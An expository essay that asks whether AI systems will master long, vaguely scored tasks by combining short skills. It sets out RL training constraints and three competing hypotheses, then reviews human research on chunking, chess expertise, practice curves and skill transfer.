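# Will AI learn long tasks as people do, by combining shorter skills?

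## What the question asks and what each answer predicts

Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Since about 2024 their developers have also trained them heavily to do work, such as writing software, proving theorems and searching the web. Most of that training uses short tasks that a computer can score immediately. A typical task is to write a ten-line function, perhaps one that sorts a list of dates, which then passes or fails tests that run in under a second.

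An engineer might spend a month improving a software library, which is shared code that other programmers build on. Some users want it to be faster, and others want nothing they depend on to change, so the engineer has to decide what "better" means before doing much work. The engineer then works for weeks with the consequences of early choices, and may learn only a year later, from who stayed and who left, whether those choices were good. Even then, other events that year will also have affected who stayed.

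Will AI systems that have mastered writing a single function learn to handle a whole software library? If so, will they learn as people do, by combining skills from smaller jobs? People practise some of these skills until they run as single units, which psychologists call chunks.

The function and the library differ in both length and feedback, and these two differences are easy to confuse. Researchers who measure AI define a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, however long the AI system takes. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, based its measure on this definition in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds about 80% of the time.

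Longer tasks usually give murkier feedback, because they involve more decisions and their results arrive later and depend more on the outside world. But a short task can lack an answer key, as when choosing the better of two opening sentences, and a long one can be easy to check. Proving a famous conjecture may take a mathematician years, yet once the proof is in a formal language, a program can check every line. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, remarked of OpenAI's GPT-6: "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics that carry a million dollars each, and most of them have resisted experts for decades. Editing a video takes perhaps a day or two, so length doesn't explain the difference Patel describes.

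Clear feedback is also different from having a right answer, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. Whether a chemical reaction will yield a given substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A poem that must fit a list of constraints has no single correct form, but a program can often check the constraints instantly. Training depends on how easily a person or machine can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

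### Why training favours short, checkable tasks

Developers train a language model in two main stages. The first is text prediction, or pre-training. The model is given a passage and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model broad knowledge of what people have written about.

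The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model receives a problem and writes out a series of steps towards a solution. Training makes similar attempts more likely if the result earns a reward and less likely if it fails. Much of this training is now for agents, which are language models that act in many steps using tools, for example to run code or search files. An agent practises in an environment, which might be a copy of a software project with one feature missing and a set of tests for that feature.

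According to Toner, mathematics and code fill this second stage mainly because a computer can grade them. If a person had to judge every attempt, the model would get only as many attempts as the developer could pay graders to read, and graders for harder tasks are scarcer. With automatic grading, the limit is computing power. A checkable task is one whose result a program can score.

Being able to check the result isn't enough on its own, however. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that the learner must be able to start afresh, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. Patel made a similar point about AI's slower progress at operating ordinary websites in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). A developer can check whether an online order went through, but can't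 send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would block them. Developers can get around this by building replicas of websites, but nobody can replay an election or a court case a thousand times to find out which decision won it.

Training on longer tasks also gives a model less information per token, as Toby Ord of the University of Oxford worked out in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In pre-training, a model can learn up to about 16 bits from each token at the start and perhaps 3 bits later on. A pass-or-fail task gives one bit at most, however long the attempt. Ord put a typical attempt at a hard reasoning problem above 10,000 tokens, and guessed at a million or so for an agent working on a task that would take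 a person an hour and a half. The agent's training therefore provides something like a millionth as much information per token as pre-training.

The model gets the full bit only when it succeeds half the time. If it already succeeds 99% of the time, the standard formula gives about 0.08 of a bit per attempt, so making a nearly reliable skill fully reliable is also slow. Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit can raise them, and that many of the bits in internet text are worthless. Steve Newman, a software engineer whom Ord quotes, applied the reasoning to month-long projects and concluded that a model that gets a single bit from each will improve very slowly.

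The random variation in RL's adjustments also grows with the length of the attempt, and rare rewards make it worse, as Ross Taylor and Chengxi Taylor (2026) explained in *Scaling to Long Horizons*. When an attempt of ten thousand steps fails, the failure gives little indication of which step caused it. One remedy they described is a critic, a second model that estimates partway through how well the attempt is going, but developers must train that model too.

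So companies have put their money into tasks that are cheap to practise and easy to score. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Chris Barber and JS Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, which they call central to how the leading companies train. Code has held the largest share of published RL work, according to *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), Paper Instruments' announcement of a model for office work. The company now trains with RL on legal and financial documents that no program can mark right or wrong, using a reward designed for each task. It has a product to sell, but its explanation of why others stayed with code agrees with Toner's.

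### Three answers

Patel's June essay describes the companies' plan as a bet that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks will acquire general problem-solving skills, including the ability to make progress for weeks on a vague problem despite setbacks. Whether the plan succeeds depends on skill composition, which means doing a new, larger task by combining skills learned on smaller ones. Researchers and forecasters hold roughly three views of how skill composition works.

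The most hopeful answer is free composition, which predicts that once a system can do the parts reliably, it can do longer tasks with little extra training. Suppose each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, so that a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 99% per step, a system has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 690. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lets the system finish tasks about ten times longer with the same chance of success, even if it learns nothing new about long tasks.

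In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Newman quotes a forecaster who wrote that an AI that can plan, divide up a task and notice its mistakes will move quickly to longer tasks by "essentially applying the same skills over and over". Toner observed that models had apparently learned some of these habits, such as backtracking after an error, from mathematics and code, and that the habits should be useful almost anywhere. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) propose that if a model and its harness learn together to split a large problem well, every piece can be familiar to the model even when the whole problem is new. A harness is the software around a model that selects the model's input text and carries out its actions.

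If free composition is right, a model that has practised only the parts of a long task should do almost as well on it as one that has practised the whole task. Its reliability on short tasks should predict its success on long ones. Unclear feedback should be a modest obstacle, because the model would already have learned from short tasks how to check its own progress. This view is weakest on how the model learns to split up a task, since a worker may be able to do every part of a job without knowing what the parts are.

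The more cautious shared-elements answer predicts that training on short tasks helps with long ones only to the extent that the long ones reuse the trained parts. This resembles an old psychological theory of how people transfer skills. It also predicts that AI will improve more slowly at skills needed only in long tasks, such as choosing goals, judging half-finished work, and recovering from its own errors. Writing a ten-line function gives almost no practice in any of these.

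Newman argues for something close to this, drawing on two of his own projects. In 2005 he and two friends wrote the first version of what became Google Docs in about four months, fixing problems as they came up and keeping the whole system in their heads. From 2011 he built Scalyr, a service for analysing the activity logs of large web applications, which took a growing team ten years and about 100 person-years of work. There he had to review a month of breakdowns and find the one change that would prevent a whole class of them. When the largest customer left, the company spent months deciding what it was good at. Newman thinks small projects don't need such skills and don't necessarily teach them.

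On this view, progress should be uneven. Models should learn early to translate a large program from one programming language to another, with tests for every part, because this repeats what training rewards. The month on the library should lag behind checkable tasks of the same length until someone trains the missing skills. Short exercises in those skills, such as deciding which of two half-built designs is sounder, should help. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described the extreme case, in which AI is superb at everything people put into a training environment and disappointing outside it. Millidge thought this unlikely, because RL already generalises to some extent in practice. John Schulman, another guest and a co-founder of OpenAI, expected weaker judgment and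 poor self-checking to keep holding models back for some time, even as each new model closes some of the gaps.

People also disagree about how much a missing skill matters. Ord has written that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and expects AI research to yield too because so much of it consists of well-defined problems with measurable results. The essay sharply shortened Patel's forecast for superintelligence. But its argument requires AI to be very good at research whose results can be checked, and leaves vague tasks to the better systems that such research would produce.

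The third answer, whole-task practice, is that ability on long tasks grows mainly with training on long tasks. Long tasks have demands of their own, such as keeping track of what has changed since the beginning and not building on an early mistake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that a model may get worse if its developers train it on short stretches of text and then use it on long ones. Patel took this as a hint that training on short stretches doesn't necessarily carry over to long tasks, though he allowed that he might be reading too much into the remark.

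If whole-task practice is right, the pace depends on how much long training companies can afford, and Ord's arithmetic describes the main constraint. AI should get better at long checkable tasks as developers add them to training. Developers can make some of these tasks cheaply by chaining short problems so that each needs the answer to the one before. But these chains are long without being vague, and developers could not train on the month on the library until they had a usable way to score it.

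*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tests free composition against whole-task practice fairly directly. It compares a model trained with RL on single skills with one trained with RL on combined skills, and tests each model on both kinds of task. In the simplest version, the combined task is to insert many items into a store of data one after another, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Free composition predicts that the two models will score nearly the same on long chains, while whole-task practice predicts a wide gap.

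The shared-elements answer's prediction is less clear here. Every step in the chain has been trained, but keeping the running state correct might count as an extra element, and supporters could decide that it does after seeing the result. The answer makes a testable prediction only if they name the elements beforehand.

Human learning partly fits all three answers. A competent cook can usually follow a new recipe on the first try, because it combines familiar steps in a new order. A student who has written only three-paragraph essays tends to struggle with a thesis, even though the sentences are no harder to write. Newman says he could not have built Scalyr when he was younger, and credits his later ability to years of large projects at Google, where he learned by making mistakes.

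People can also become decent project managers after only a few long projects, whereas Patel estimates that models learn from examples during training about a millionth as efficiently as humans do. An AI system could therefore learn long tasks the same way as Newman, through practice on whole projects, and still need far more projects than anyone could set up and score.

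## How people build complex skills from chunks

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how small skills grow into large ones, and many of their explanations rely on chunks. A chunk can be a pattern a person recognises or an action they perform. For example, a fluent reader takes in whole words, while a child learning to read takes in letters. The idea grew out of memory experiments, and the best early ones tested how much a person can hold in mind at once.

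### Counting items instead of information

Memory span is the longest list a person can repeat in order after hearing it once. In *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), Miller first expected the amount of information in the list to set the limit. Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits. If 23 bits were the limit, people should be able to repeat 23 binary digits (zeros and ones, worth one bit each) but only two or three words drawn at random from a set of 1,000, since each word carries about ten bits. In an experiment by Hayes, people managed about nine binary digits and about five words, so the span fell by less than half even though each word carried ten times as much information as a binary digit.

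Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of chunks, however much each contains, so people can remember more by building bigger chunks. Someone learning Morse code first hears every dot and dash separately, then letters, then words and whole phrases.

Sidney Smith tested this by teaching people to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 111 became 7. Twenty volunteers studied one code for five or ten minutes. They could then repeat longer strings of binary digits, but the gain was smaller than the code should have allowed, apparently because they lost part of the next group while still translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself on each code for much longer. He could already repeat 12 digits between 0 and 7, so by packing three binary digits into each he could repeat 36 binary digits. With larger groups he reached about 40. The volunteers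 understood the code as well as Smith did, but he could use it without stopping to think.

### What a chess master sees

Smith's chunks were artificial, and the most influential evidence that real expertise works similarly comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, but spend their time on better ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after seeing it for a few seconds.

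In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player (rated Class A) and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then set up as much of it as possible on an empty board. Some positions came from real games, and others had the same pieces scattered over the board at random. The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly at the first attempt. The figures for random positions are estimates from a graph.

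| Position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a real game (24–26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| End of a real game (12–15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random arrangement of a middle game | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master's advantage vanished when the pieces were scattered, which suggests that it came from recognising arrangements familiar from years of play, not from a better memory overall.

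Chase and Simon also tried to find where one chunk ended and the next began. They filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view. Players usually placed pieces from a single glance less than two seconds apart, and took longer when they looked again. Pauses of more than two seconds also appeared when the players worked from memory. Pieces placed without such a pause between them tended to defend each other, stand on neighbouring squares or share a colour, while pieces separated by a pause were related only about as often as pieces picked at random. Most of the master's chunks belonged to three common types, including pawn chains and castled-king positions.

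Even then, the theory didn't fit the results perfectly. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces in middle-game positions and the beginner's 2.4, as expected. But the master also recalled more chunks, about eight against the beginner's five, although the theory predicted the same number for everyone. Chase and Simon thought the master might be linking chunks together, or working out some missing pieces from general knowledge of chess.

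The finding that strong chess players recall random positions no better than weak players became a textbook fact, but it was not quite right. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments that had used random positions. In 12 of them the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest, and the exception was the 1973 study, which had only three players. Most of the experiments had been too small to detect the difference individually. Players recall roughly one extra piece for every 400 points of Elo rating, which is based on their results, compared with about five extra pieces on real positions. A player who knows more patterns will find a few of them by chance even on a random board, and Gobet and Simon's computer simulations produced this small advantage without any further assumption. Their correction therefore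 strengthens the chunking theory, although it undermines the clear-cut demonstration that made the theory famous.

Herbert Simon and a colleague estimated that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, about as many as the words a competent English speaker knows. Simon and Chase thought that acquiring them took about 10,000 hours of play and study. According to the theory, storing a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so storing 50,000 would take only about 110 hours. Most of the 10,000 hours must be spent on something else, presumably including waiting for rare patterns to come up often enough to be worth remembering.

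### Remembering eighty digits

One student's performance posed a stronger challenge to the idea that memory has a few slots. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reported that he raised his digit span from 7 to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) then gave a full account of how he did it. The student, known as SF, had ordinary memory and intelligence for an undergraduate. For about an hour a day, two to five days a week, an experimenter read him random digits at one per second. The next list was one digit longer if he repeated the digits correctly and one digit shorter if he made a mistake.

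For the first four days SF repeated the digits to himself, as nearly everyone does, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth his digit span jumped, and he reported that he was turning digits into running times. SF was a good long-distance runner, so he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages for groups that made no sense as times, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6. After about 100 sessions he was coding 95% of the digits in ways like these. Another volunteer had done about as well as SF for the first four days, but he never found a code, barely improved and left after a couple of weeks.

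Two years of practice made SF the best digit memoriser on record but did not improve his memory in general. His span for random consonants stayed at about seven throughout.

Running times alone can't explain how SF recalled 80 digits, because seven chunks of four digits make only 28. Chase and Ericsson found that he was putting the groups into long-term memory, the large and lasting store that holds a person's knowledge. Psychologists had thought this store was too slow for such a task. At first SF remembered almost nothing after a session. Later he could recall more than 90% of the digits from the preceding hour, and after about four months he could recognise groups he had heard earlier in the week.

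He also needed a way to find the groups again in the right order. Chase and Ericsson called his solution a retrieval structure, a fixed scheme of places prepared before the list begins. It resembles the old technique of speakers who imagined the parts of a speech in the rooms of a house and then mentally walked through it. According to Delaney (2018), the expert recalls the list by rebuilding the scheme, which supplies a cue for each place, and the cue brings back the digits stored there. When items arrive very fast, a structure practised on one kind of material doesn't work for another, which helps explain his result with consonants.

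### Two accounts of expert memory

In 1995, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch built on this work with a general theory of what they called long-term working memory. Working memory is what a person keeps available while doing a task, and in the older view, it holds only a few chunks. Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that experts extend it by storing the result of each stage of their work in long-term memory, with cues for retrieving it later. The cues may come from a prepared structure like SF's, from the expert's knowledge of the subject, or from both. Ericsson and Kintsch applied the theory to waiters remembering orders, people multiplying large numbers in their heads, doctors making diagnoses, and ordinary reading. If they are right, practice in a field gives people a larger working memory for that field, which is important for long tasks because they require keeping track of decisions made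 much earlier.

A small temporary store also doesn't seem to explain chess masters' recall. If a master held a position there as seven chunks, a second task should wipe it out, but interruptions reduce masters' recall only slightly. In *Templates in chess memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players several boards in a row for five seconds each. With practice, one master learned to rebuild as many as nine boards and 160 pieces, far more than the 35 pieces in seven chunks of five.

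Gobet and Simon proposed that patterns a chess player meets very often develop into templates, which are larger structures with a core that never changes and slots for details that do. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* gives an example that their computer program, CHREST, learned by studying games. Its core contains 13 pieces, including a white knight on c3 and a black bishop on g7. Its slots hold details of the current position, such as a white king on g1 and a white rook on e1. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, while learning a new chunk takes eight seconds, so a master who recognises the template can memorise much of a position at a glance. Consistent with this, masters who saw a real position for one second recalled it about as well as players one class below them who saw it for ten.

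The two theories disagree about how general an expert's memory structures are. For chess, Ericsson and Kintsch proposed a structure that covers all 64 squares, so that a player could attach any piece to any square. Gobet and Simon object that such a structure would let masters remember random positions far better than they do. A template helps only when a position resembles those the player has studied, which fits the very small advantage masters have on random positions. Gobet and Simon also object that the 64-square theory gives too few timings to yield exact predictions. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, compared four theories and judged that templates fitted the chess data best, though he is not a neutral judge because he helped develop the template theory. The objection about random positions is still a good one, and I know of no easy way for a 64-square theory to answer it.

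According to the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*, David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang argue that part of chess experts' advantage comes from knowledge of strategy, which can apply to positions that look nothing alike. If so, stored patterns of pieces are only part of what a master has learned.

### Why practice helps less and less

Practice also makes people faster, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that one formula, the power law of practice, describes this speed-up across a wide range of tasks:

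*T* = *B* × *N*^(−*α*)

Here *T* is the time a task takes on the *N*th attempt, *B* is the time on the first attempt, and *α* sets how fast the learner improves. If the first attempt takes 10 seconds and *α* is 0.3, the tenth takes about 5 seconds, the hundredth 2.5 and the thousandth 1.3. In this example, each halving of the time takes ten times as many attempts as the one before.

Newell and Rosenbloom explained the slowdown with chunks. Large chunks save the most time, but the learner gets very few chances to form them. Suppose a learner practises on 1,000 random digits. Each of the ten digits turns up about 100 times. The same 1,000 digits make 500 pairs, and there are 100 possible pairs, so each pair turns up about five times. They make only 250 sequences of four, and there are 10,000 possible sequences, so the learner will probably never meet any particular one. Meeting every sequence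 of four about five times would take 200,000 digits, 200 times as much practice as the pairs needed.

A simplified derivation turns this into the formula, using three assumptions. First, the time for one attempt, *T*, is proportional to the number of chunks the learner must handle, so if a typical chunk covers *s* elements, *T* is proportional to 1/*s*. Second, people form chunks at a steady rate while they work, so the number they have stored is proportional to *t*, their total practice time. Third, the number of chunks needed to reach size *s* grows as *s* to some power *k*.

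The last two assumptions imply that *s* grows as *t*^(1/*k*), so *T* shrinks as *t*^(−1/*k*). As attempts get shorter, the learner fits more of them into each hour, so the number of attempts *N* grows as *t*^(1 + 1/*k*). *T* is therefore proportional to *N*^(−1/(*k* + 1)), which is the power law with *α* equal to 1/(*k* + 1).

The power law depends mostly on the third assumption. With random digits, the number of possible patterns multiplies by ten for each extra digit, which is much faster than any fixed power of *s*. Ten chunks cover the single digits, about 100 cover the pairs and about 1,000 cover the triples. Each tenfold increase in chunks therefore cuts the time per attempt to a half, then a third, then a quarter of the time needed with single digits, so improvement slows more than the power law predicts. Improvement usually slows less in real tasks, because some large patterns, such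 as chess openings, recur far more often than they would by chance.

In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) put a limited version of the chunking theory into a program and gave it a task with 1,023 possible signals. In the human version, one or more of ten lights come on and the person presses the matching keys. Each light comes on in about half of the trials, but each combination appears only once in 1,023 trials. The program formed chunks as it practised, and its speed followed a power law.

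It is less certain whether individual people's speed follows a power law. Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued in 2000 that the power law is largely a product of averaging. They favoured an exponential curve, in which each attempt removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save. Under a power law, that fraction shrinks with practice.

Averaging across learners could mislead. Suppose two learners each start with one second of avoidable delay. The faster learner halves it every 10 attempts and the slower one every 100. At first their average delay falls by nearly 4% per attempt, mostly because of the faster learner. After 100 attempts, that learner has almost no avoidable delay left, and the average falls by only about 0.7% per attempt. The average's percentage rate of improvement declines, as it would under a power law, although neither learner's own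 rate has changed.

Anderson (1999) noted an argument that earlier comparisons may have favoured the power law because they often left out the minimum time that remains after any amount of practice. People also change methods, for example from working out a sum to remembering the answer, and a curve that mixes two methods need not follow either formula. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues pointed out that both formulas assume improvement is fastest at the very beginning, which isn't always so. Using methods that avoid the averaging problem, they found that most of the kinds of task they examined fitted a delayed exponential law, in which learning starts slowly and then speeds up.

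The dispute weakens one argument for chunking, since the theory was meant to explain a curve that many individuals may not follow. It doesn't affect the evidence from chess or digit span. The point about rare patterns also holds whatever the curve's exact shape, because people can't learn to recognise a sequence they have hardly ever encountered.

### Turning reasoning into rules

A skill requires acting on a pattern as well as recognising it. Simon's account links each chunk to an action, so a chess player who recognises a weakly defended king thinks of an attacking move. In computer models of human thinking, these links are if–then rules, and two such models, Soar and ACT-R, show how slow reasoning might turn into quick responses.

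Rosenbloom and Newell developed Soar with John Laird in the 1980s. When Soar's rules don't settle what to do next, it treats the decision as a smaller problem and works through the options. It then traces which facts the answer depended on and stores a new rule that goes straight from those facts to the answer. Suppose a delivery program must choose between two roads to the station. It simulates both and finds that the left-hand road crosses a closed bridge. It stores the rule that if the destination is the station and the bridge is closed, it should turn right. The rule works for a van of any colour because the reasoning didn't depend on colour.

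In ACT-R, John Anderson's computer model of human thinking, a beginner starts with facts and general rules for using them. To add 3 and 4, one rule looks up the sum in memory and another writes it down. With practice, the model merges the two rules and the fact into a single rule that writes 7 when the problem is 3 + 4. The new rule skips the memory search but doesn't help with 3 + 5. Researchers have tested how far such narrow rules carry over to other tasks, for instance by studying trained typists who switch from one text editor to another.

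In both models, the program must be able to solve a problem slowly before it can learn to solve it quickly. Learning to solve it quickly still helps a lot with long tasks, because automatic steps leave more attention for the rest. For example, an engineer who can write a loop without thinking about how has more attention for deciding whether the loop is needed.

### Unfamiliar problems and the choice of goals

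Chunks also help somewhat with new problems. Chase and Simon suggested that a player recognises a pattern, which suggests a move, and then imagines the board after that move. The imagined board contains patterns that suggest further moves. By repeating this, a player can reach positions that nobody has seen before while using only familiar knowledge. This is a fairly pure example of combining skills, and it works only if the new positions contain enough that the player knows. The master in the 1973 experiment complained about positions that looked "unreasonable" or came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and recalled them less well than de Groot's masters had recalled quieter ones.

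Chunking explains how SF's use of running times became fast and reliable over the next two years. It is harder to explain how he got the idea, which came suddenly on the fifth day, after a few hours with a method that had stopped working. The other volunteer had practiced just as much and never thought of anything similar. SF already knew a great deal about running, and he noticed that he could use this knowledge for an unrelated task. Soar and ACT-R explain little about such a discovery, because both start with methods that a programmer has supplied.

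The experimenters also chose the goals. SF knew that he had to repeat the digits in order, and he found out within minutes whether he had succeeded. A chess player may not know for hours whether a plan was sound, but the rules define winning. Deliberate practice, in which a coach designs training to correct particular weaknesses, also usually begins with someone who knows what good performance looks like. An engineer improving a software library can use thousands of familiar patterns to read the code and spot a likely fault. Choosing between users who want more speed and users who want nothing to change is a different kind of problem, which these experiments did not test.

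## How far human skills transfer to new tasks

The student who learned to repeat 79 digits never got better at remembering consonants. Transfer is the effect that practice on one task has on performance in another. It is called near transfer if the two tasks are alike and far transfer if they are not. Many educators used to expect far transfer. Their theory, formal discipline, goes back to Plato. It held that Latin and mathematics strengthen the whole mind, as exercise strengthens a muscle. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested part of this idea in 1901, and much of the later work on transfer starts from their results.

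### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth, in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, asked six people to estimate the areas of pieces of paper by eye. Some pieces were rectangles of nearly the same shape, and others were triangles, circles and irregular figures of similar size. They then practised on rectangles alone, looking up the true area after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses, their average error on these rectangles was between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres.

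Then they took the first test again, without seeing the true areas. Their average errors on the other shapes now ranged from 5 to 21 square centimetres. Four of the six had improved on these shapes since the first test, and two had got worse. Compared with their first test, all but one did better on the rectangles than on the other shapes. Even on the rectangles, five of the six made bigger errors than they had at the end of practice, which suggests that much of their skill depended on constant correction.

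Thorndike and Woodworth then looked for what could have carried over. A volunteer might judge that a triangle was about as big as a rectangle of 49 square centimetres, a size learned in practice. Another might have noticed a habit of guessing too low and learned to allow for it. Volunteers could use this knowledge in both the practice and the test. Thorndike and Woodworth called such shared parts identical elements, and concluded that practice on one task affects another only where the two have elements in common. They described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations".

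In the third paper of the series, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had five people practise marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after the practice, they marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A among 500 capitals. They improved less on these tests than on the practised task, and more in speed than in accuracy. Accuracy improved most clearly on words containing *s* and *p* or *e* and *r*, which share a letter with the practised pair. Eight people who did not practise between the two rounds of tests also got up to 14% faster, so part of the trained group's gain probably came from taking the tests twice.

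Thorndike and Woodworth called these experiments rough. The samples were tiny, and some pages were harder than others. Some of the results also look like fairly broad transfer. After 90 minutes of marking verbs, one person was only about 3% faster at marking other parts of speech, but made 4 errors instead of 15. The experiments are good evidence against a general power of attention that any practice strengthens equally. They are weaker evidence of how much two tasks must share before practice on one helps with the other, because Thorndike had no exact definition of an element, so he couldn't identify the shared ones beforehand.

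### Counting the shared rules

In the 1980s Mark Singley and John Anderson proposed that the elements are the if–then rules of Anderson's computer models. For example, a rule might be "if the next correction is on another line, move to that line." Singley and Anderson tested the idea with three text-editing programs. According to a review by the National Academies, they wrote 107 rules that could simulate the use of all three. Some rules applied to every editor, some to two, and some to only one. The more of a new editor's rules a person already knew, the less time they should need to learn it.

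Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, describes the experiment in detail. Students from a secretarial school spent three hours a day for six days using text editors to make corrections marked on printed pages. Two of the editors, ED and EDT, were line editors, which show one line at a time and take typed commands. The third, Emacs, shows a page on the screen and lets the user move around in it. Some students used Emacs throughout. Others began with a line editor, and some of them switched to the other line editor after two days. All the students used Emacs on the last two days.

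Singley and Anderson measured transfer as a share of the improvement that practice on the new editor itself would have given:

*transfer* = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* − *C*)

*A* is the time per correction for beginners on their first day, *B* is the time for people who have just switched from another editor, and *C* is the time for people who have used the same editor on all the earlier days. With ED, beginners took 115 seconds per correction. People who had used EDT, another line editor, for two days took 46 seconds on their first day with ED, and people who had used ED all along took 44. Transfer was therefore (115 − 46)/(115 − 44), or 97%, so two days on EDT helped almost as much as two days on ED.

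The table splits each correction into two parts, finding the right line and changing it. It counts only planning time, since the students could already type, and compares their transfer with the amounts two theories predict.

| Part of the correction | Switch | Students | Shared rules | Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| Finding the line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
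| Finding the line | Line editor to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Changing the line | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Changing the line | Line editor to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

Counting shared rules correctly predicts that learning one line editor helps people learn another more than it helps them learn Emacs. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) reports that rules of this kind also successfully predicted training times for two screen editors that differed only in the order of their commands. But Singley and Anderson's count explains only about half of the transfer to Emacs, so the students evidently carried over something the rules did not include.

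### Smaller elements

Taatgen's explanation is that rules are too large to be the basic elements. In Taatgen's computer model, which extends ACT-R, the mind has a workspace with slots for what a person sees, remembers and is about to do. A primitive element either compares the contents of two slots or copies one slot's contents into another. The model has about 1,700 of these elements, none specific to any subject. A beginner carries them out one by one, recalling their order. With practice, the model joins elements that often follow one another into larger units.

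Suppose the model learns to count from 2 to 5. It says a number, recalls the next one, checks whether it has reached the end, and repeats. It is then asked, "Is a canary an animal?" It recalls that a canary is a bird, checks whether "bird" is the category in the question, and then recalls that a bird is an animal. Counting and classifying use different facts but share most of their steps, so the model learns the second task faster after the first. It only has to learn what to look up, and what to say when it finds an answer or runs out of facts.

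In this model, too much practice can make a skill less useful elsewhere. Early practice builds units that work in any task with the same pattern. Later practice adds details, such as which key deletes a line in Emacs, that make the unit faster but limit it to one task. In Taatgen's simulations, transfer between text editors falls as practice on the first one continues. Evidence for such a decline in people is limited, though Anderson and a colleague found it with one reasoning task. If something similar happens in AI training, drilling an AI on one kind of short exercise until it is nearly perfect may add little to its ability on other tasks.

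Taatgen also modelled a 1986 experiment by Renée Elio that comes close to skill composition. Elio taught people a six-step calculation of an imaginary pollution score. After 50 problems, they switched to a new procedure. One group kept the basic calculations but combined the results differently, another kept the method of combining but had new calculations, and a third had to learn both. People did familiar steps faster than new ones, even when the surrounding procedure had changed. The third group also benefited from its earlier practice, although none of its steps were the same. Rules specific to each calculation can explain the first result, but explaining the second requires something more general, such as the habit of keeping a result in mind for use in a later step.

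The improved fit to the text-editor data deserves some caution because Taatgen built the model after the results were known and decided which steps each task contains. The program also reorders the steps of a new task to match old ones as closely as it can, which makes transfer more likely. Still, the model gives a clear account of how tasks with different subject matter could share parts.

### Knowing a solution without seeing that it fits

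The students in the text-editor experiment knew they were editing text, but outside the laboratory people often have to work out which of their skills apply to a problem. The best-known test of this ability uses a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither the tumour nor the tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only there.

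In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave some students a story with the same solution before they saw the puzzle. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on every road to it will explode if a large force passes. He divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they all arrive at once. Of 50 students who did not read a story, 8% found the converging rays. Among students who read the story and were told it might contain a hint, 76% found at least part of the solution.

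In another experiment, students first memorised three stories, including the general's, for what they thought was a memory test. Twelve then received a hint that one of the stories might help with the puzzle, though not which one or how, and 11 of them solved it. Only three of the 15 students who received no hint solved it, and two of those three gave partial answers and said they had not thought of using the stories. The two groups remembered the general's story equally well.

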